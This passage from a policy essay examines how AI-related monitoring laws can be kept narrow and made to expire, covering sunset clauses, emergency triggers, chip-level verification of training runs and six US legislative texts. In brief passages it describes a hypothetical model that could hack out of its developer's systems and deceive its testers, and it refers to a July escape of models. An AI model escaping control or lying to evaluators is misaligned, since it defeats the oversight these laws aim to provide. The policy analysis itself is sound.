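| 5% | 20% | 0.5 | 2 points |
| 5% | 20% | 1 | 1 point |
| 5% | 20% | 2 | 0.5 points |
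| 5% | 20% | 0.05 | 20 points |
| 5% | 2% | 0.5 | 0.2 points |
| 20% | 20% | 0.5 | 8 points |
| 0.1% | 20% | 0.5 | 0.04 points |

The highest answer is 500 times the lowest, and thoughtful people hold views close to every row. Someone who shares LeCun's doubts about extinction would start near the last row. Someone who shares Caplan's worry would lean towards a high w. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom 80,000 Hours cites, counts an inescapable dystopia as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction, since both could destroy humanity's future. A repressive government that fell after 30 years would be terrible but far less bad than extinction, so a much lower w would make sense for it.

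The formula also leaves out harms that are nearly certain, such as the cost of inspections and the conversations people avoid because they might be watched. Monitoring could reduce the risk of repression if it stopped a company or a general from using AI to seize power. It could also increase the risk of catastrophe by driving research into secret military laboratories, where fewer people would notice a mistake.

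Cremer and Kemp warn that numbers like these can make guesses look scientific, and that an enormous imagined loss can justify almost anything, even if the loss is very unlikely. That is a good reason not to use the formula to choose a policy, but it can still show what someone has to believe to support a policy.

On Caplan's estimate, the chance of a lasting totalitarian world government is about half a percent this century, so adding two percentage points would make it five times as likely. A register of large chip clusters seems very unlikely to add that much, so even a small reduction in the risk of catastrophe could justify it. A worldwide system that lets governments search everyone's conversations could much more plausibly do so, and its supporters would have to show that it reduces the risk of catastrophe by far more.

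## What rules would keep AI monitoring narrow and let it end?

Many of the powers that lasted or spread in earlier crises did so through gaps that a legislature could have closed when it wrote the law. A law on AI monitoring could close them with seven rules:

1. Name one narrow purpose.
2. Ban other uses of the data.
3. Set dates for deleting it.
4. Make the power expire, with a short, fixed period for winding it down.
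5. Have an outsider measure whether the monitoring works.
6. Publish every legal interpretation that officials rely on.
7. Let courts review orders quickly.

Every one of them would sometimes stop officials from catching somebody dangerous.

### What officials may do with the data

The purpose of the monitoring has to be narrow enough for a judge to tell when an official has gone beyond it. "Finding undeclared training runs above 10²⁶ operations" is narrow enough, but "protecting national security" is not. The word "relevant" in section 215 of the Patriot Act set almost no limit in practice. With a narrow purpose, inspectors who found a danger the legislature had not foreseen, such as a stolen model on a lawful cluster, would need an ordinary warrant or a new law to pursue it.

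A ban on using monitoring data for other purposes works best when the data would be useless for those purposes anyway. Australia made it a crime to use data from its COVIDSafe app for anything but contact tracing, and a law on AI monitoring could also bar prosecutors from using the data as evidence. But police in Mainz obtained contact-tracing data that German law barred them from using, so it also helps to store data where police can't get them just by asking. The drawback is that these restrictions might keep police from using a conversation that would have solved a murder. An exception for imminent threats to life would cover the most urgent cases, though each exception makes the next easier to argue for. Since companies do most of the monitoring of AI users, the ban also has to cover data they voluntarily give to officials.

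Deletion dates matter more now that language models can search old archives cheaply. Thirty days might be enough for conversations, while chip counts, which reveal much less about people, could be kept for years. The dates should also apply to copies and analysts' notes. The law should specify whether a court can suspend deletion, as one did in The New York Times's case against OpenAI. But if investigators discover a theft of model weights a year after it happened, the useful records may already have been deleted.

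### How the power ends

The grandfathering clauses for Section 215 and Section 702 both let surveillance outlast the law. A better clause would forbid new targets once the law expires and end every existing order within 90 days. Allowing no winding-down period would be a mistake, because legislators who wanted reforms might give up on them for fear of a sudden gap in surveillance.

A firm expiry date can also end useful monitoring by accident, as it did for the American chemical security programme. A guaranteed vote that no single member could block, held in both houses before the deadline, would prevent that.

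Any rule tied to a compute threshold should have a short term because Ho's best guess is that a rule meant for a few companies could apply to hobbyists within five years. Berman's paradox is also a reason for legislators to be wary of accepting an expiry date in place of limits on the data.

In Germany, agencies largely judged their own powers. To avoid repeating that failure, an independent reviewer with access to the secret files would count false alarms and the cases in which monitoring made a difference. Counting successes is not enough to judge a system meant to deter people, because inspectors who find no secret training runs may have deterred them all or missed them all. Testers could start 20 undeclared runs and see how many the inspectors find. Some details of the results would have to stay secret, because publishing them could show cheats where the gaps are.

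The reviewer also needs protection, as the American oversight board's loss of its quorum showed. If the law allowed the monitoring power to be renewed only after the reviewer had reported, a government that left the reviewer's seats empty would lose that power.

### Secret law and late courts

Publishing legal interpretations would have exposed the secret reading of section 215 seven years before Snowden did. A law could bar officials from relying on any interpretation they had not published within 60 days, while letting them withhold names and methods. Publication would usually do little harm, though a published ruling might have warned some terrorists to avoid ordinary telephones.

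The Trump administration's reviews of frontier models are a current example of the problem. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reports that an ethics group has sued for information about what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime."

Courts have to review orders early enough for their rulings to matter, which did not happen with the June 2026 order against Anthropic. LawAI argues that even if the order was justified, the government was improvising with powers not designed for frontier AI and denied the company due process. A judge could review such an order within days and still rule on its legality if officials withdrew it.

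Users need help challenging monitoring orders more than companies do, because most will never learn that anyone searched their conversations. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court can already appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government, and an AI law could require such appointments. The risk is that a judge might wrongly block an urgent order, which is Posner and Vermeule's main concern.

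### Ackerman's rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed a stronger kind of sunset clause in 2004 and developed it in his book *Before the Next Attack* (2006). After an attack, the president could use emergency powers for about a week without approval from Congress. A simple majority of Congress could then extend them for two months. The next two months would require 60 percent, the two after that 70 percent, and every later extension 80 percent. These rising thresholds would let the powers continue while most people still recognized an emergency, but would prevent a shrinking majority from renewing them.

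Past votes give a rough idea of how Ackerman's rule would work. Section 702 won 72 percent of House votes at its renewal in 2012, 61 percent in 2018 and 65 percent in 2024. If those renewals had needed 60, 70 and 80 percent, the power would have ended in January 2018, and the country would have lost a programme with successes against terrorism, though members might have voted differently under those thresholds. The chemical programme would have cleared every threshold in the House. The rule favours monitoring that almost everyone supports, which is not always the most effective kind.

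Minow (2006), in *The Constitution as Black Box During National Emergencies*, admires the aim but doubts that the rule would work. Congress could drop it by a simple majority just when it was about to become a constraint. The executive would also still control most of the information about the threat. She sees no sign that time calms people's fears, since Congress had just renewed the Patriot Act more than four years after the attacks.

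Putting the rule in a constitution would answer her first objection, but governments can still avoid it. South Africa's constitution requires 60 percent of the National Assembly to approve any extension of a state of emergency after the first. During COVID-19 the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary law. A minister extended it monthly without a vote, and it lasted just over two years.

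Minow's most fundamental objection is that terrorism has no obvious end, so "emergency" is the wrong basis for the rules. AI risk has no obvious end either. Once Ackerman's rule requires an 80 percent vote for renewal, companies that disliked inspections could end them by persuading only 21 senators, even if their models had become more dangerous. The rule therefore suits drastic, short-lived powers, such as shutting down a model or searching conversations without a warrant, better than routine inspections.

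### When may officials act at once?

If legislators define an emergency in advance, officials have less room to stretch the word later. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends that the US government write plans for particular AI dangers, choose "red-lines" or "triggers" that activate them, and hold regular drills.

In one scenario, a company's new model speeds up its AI research tenfold. Tests suggest the model may soon be able to hack out of the company's systems, and the testers doubt they could tell if it was lying. The company uses the model anyway because it fears a less careful rival will build something similar. Some employees are alarmed but do not know whom to call.

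Wasil and colleagues would give those employees a hotline staffed by experts. Officials would also interview staff regularly and place inspectors inside the company, and an emergency unit would alert the president's security advisers. Much of this would be long-term monitoring for an emergency that may never come. But without it, the government may learn of the danger late and use whatever powers are available, as it did in June.

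Thresholds for what a model can do are another kind of trigger. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes a framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI in which reaching a "yellow line" calls for extra safeguards and oversight, and crossing a "red line" can stop development or release. But preparing for emergencies can also increase monitoring of users. China's official emergency guidelines for generative AI recommend automatic, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

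American proposals differ on how imminent the harm must be. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes a strict test in Anthropic's draft. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the companies might pay, would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. According to *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (Neely, 2026), the department would then have to ask a judge to block the release.

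Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The main difficulty is probably the word "imminent". A model that could help someone make a pathogen might be in public use for months before anyone tried. The July escape of OpenAI's models, which did limited damage, might not have met the test either. Neely welcomes a test that courts can enforce but warns that companies tend to set standards they can meet.

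Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that a bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm." Officials can determine whether a model meets that standard before anyone dies. But if most frontier models eventually meet it, the power will always be available.

A legislature could use both tests, one to allow inspections and the other to allow withdrawals. If government testers certified that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, officials could inspect its safeguards. To withdraw the model, the commerce secretary would need evidence that the safeguards had failed, and would have to show it to the company and persuade a judge within seven days. The order would lapse after 30 days unless the secretary proved that the problem remained. Nobody can write a test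 for every danger, so the secretary might also need the power to stop a model once, for 72 hours, without a certificate.

### Checking a computer without reading its data

Officials cannot misuse data they never receive. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, a researcher then at Harvard, proposed a way for inspectors to look for secret training runs without taking away a company's data or models. A check based on his design might work like this:

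1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret digital key, with which the chip can sign its records.
2. As the chip works, its built-in software occasionally computes a "hash" of the model weights in its memory. A hash is a short code that identifies the weights but does not reveal them. The chip signs the hash and stores it with the time.
3. The operator keeps the code, data and saved weights from every training run on its own premises.
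4. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their logs.
5. For each hash, the operator produces the matching weights, then repeats a short part of the training on a computer that both sides trust. The computer reports only whether the results agree and how much compute the run used.
6. If the operator cannot explain a hash, inspectors investigate a possible secret run.

Inspectors would need to check only a small sample of chips. If a secret run used 1 percent of a data centre's chips and left a hash on each, a random sample of 300 chips would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one chip from that run (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Inspectors would learn the size and timing of training runs, but not what the data contained or who used the finished model.

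The check has weaknesses. Repeating a training run rarely gives exactly the same numbers, so inspectors have to allow small differences, which a cheat could try to exploit. An owner might also tamper with the chips, and inspectors cannot sample chips they do not know about.

Parts of this system already exist. Since the H100, Nvidia's data-centre chips have been able to prove to a remote computer which built-in software they are running, a feature called attestation. Nvidia designed it mainly to protect customers' data from cloud companies. Inspectors have a harder problem, because a chip's owner can physically attack the chip. In October 2025 academic researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract signing keys from servers with Intel and AMD processors. The researchers could also use the attack to undermine Nvidia's attestation.

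Cryptographic proofs could reduce the need to trust the chip. A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator show that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the data. In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues produced such proofs for the training of an image model with 10 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Each training step took about 15 minutes to prove, so proving 100,000 steps one after another would take almost three years. Faster methods may come soon, but even a perfect proof of a declared training run would not show that the operator had no secret training run.

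These methods look ready for trials with cooperative companies, but not for policing a hostile government from a distance. MIRI's draft treaty estimates that secure on-chip monitoring will not be ready before late 2027.

### Six current texts

Three of the six main American texts are bills before Congress or drafts. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Two more are laws already passed in California and New York. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups them with a similar Illinois law as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The sixth is the outline in Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026).

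Where the table has "none described," summaries of the text mention no such clause, though the full text may contain one.

| Text | Who is monitored | What is collected | Legal basis | Expiry | Limits on reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Frontier developers | Incident reports, and tests by government evaluators inside companies | Ordinary regulation, plus emergency orders to halt a model | None described | None described |
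| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Independent evaluations | Licence needed before release | None described | None described |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Frontier developers | Independent evaluations | Ordinary regulation, plus power to block a model | None described | None described |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Safety frameworks, risk summaries, incident reports | Ordinary regulation | None | No general ban; officials may share reports with other agencies |
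| New York, RAISE Act | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Safety frameworks, incident reports | Ordinary regulation | None described | None described |
| Amodei's outline | Frontier developers | Risk assessments, outside tests, findings of evaluators inside companies | Ordinary regulation, plus power to block risky training | None described | None described |

All six texts are mainly about companies, and none appears to require the government to scan users' conversations. They could still affect users indirectly. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, which gives them a reason to watch more closely how people use the models. An incident report could also include a user's conversation, so the most valuable addition to these texts would be a clear ban on using the reports for other purposes.

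The SAFE AI Act has the widest reach of the three federal proposals. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises due process and limits the emergency power to models that pose "a serious and immediate danger." But according to Hashim and colleagues, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, while most other measures would start after 18 months. Until then, officials might be able to halt models before the safety standards that should guide those decisions are in place. An early deadline for publishing the evidence needed for an order would reduce this risk.

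The MONITOR Act would turn the administration's informal approvals into a legal licensing system. Licensing would burden developers heavily, but they could probably challenge a refusal more easily than they can challenge a private request from officials. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the bill's July version, which already put more duties on larger companies. Developers training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to report incidents, and those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a yearly independent audit.

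California's law has a partial substitute for an expiry date. From 2027, the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of the models and companies covered. That could stop an old compute threshold from gradually covering small developers, but the legislature does not have to act on the advice. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California carries out the law to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad, so weak limits on sharing reports could spread.

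### Permanent rules or temporary powers?

Most of these texts would set up permanent regulation. A permanent rule made in the ordinary way is often easier to fight than a temporary emergency order, even though permanence seems worse to anyone who fears entrenchment. An American agency usually has to publish a draft rule, take public comments and explain its decision, and a court can strike the rule down if the explanation is poor. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticizes Trump's June 2 order for relying on broad executive discretion and trying to avoid the ordinary rulemaking process.

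Minow also prefers to treat terrorism as a chronic condition. Officials who call a lasting problem an emergency can ask people to give up rights "for now", even though there is no later point at which those rights would return. If everyone knows a law will last, they have more reason to insist on terms they can live with.

Permanent law is also dangerous because it is much harder for Congress to end over a president's objection. The order against Anthropic rested on permanent law, yet it came without a draft rule or public comment. Permanence makes a power easier to contest only if the rules are public and the courts can enforce them.

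Whether a power should expire depends on what the government is monitoring. Registers of large chip clusters, inspections of frontier developers and incident reports reveal little about most people, and an accidental lapse could be dangerous, so permanent law suits them. Access to users' conversations and orders to shut down models should expire, because both are easy to abuse and conversation searches are hard for the public to see. Congress should put the permanent and expiring powers in separate laws. Otherwise a fight over users' privacy could end the inspections of data centres, or fear of losing the inspections could push members to renew the searches.
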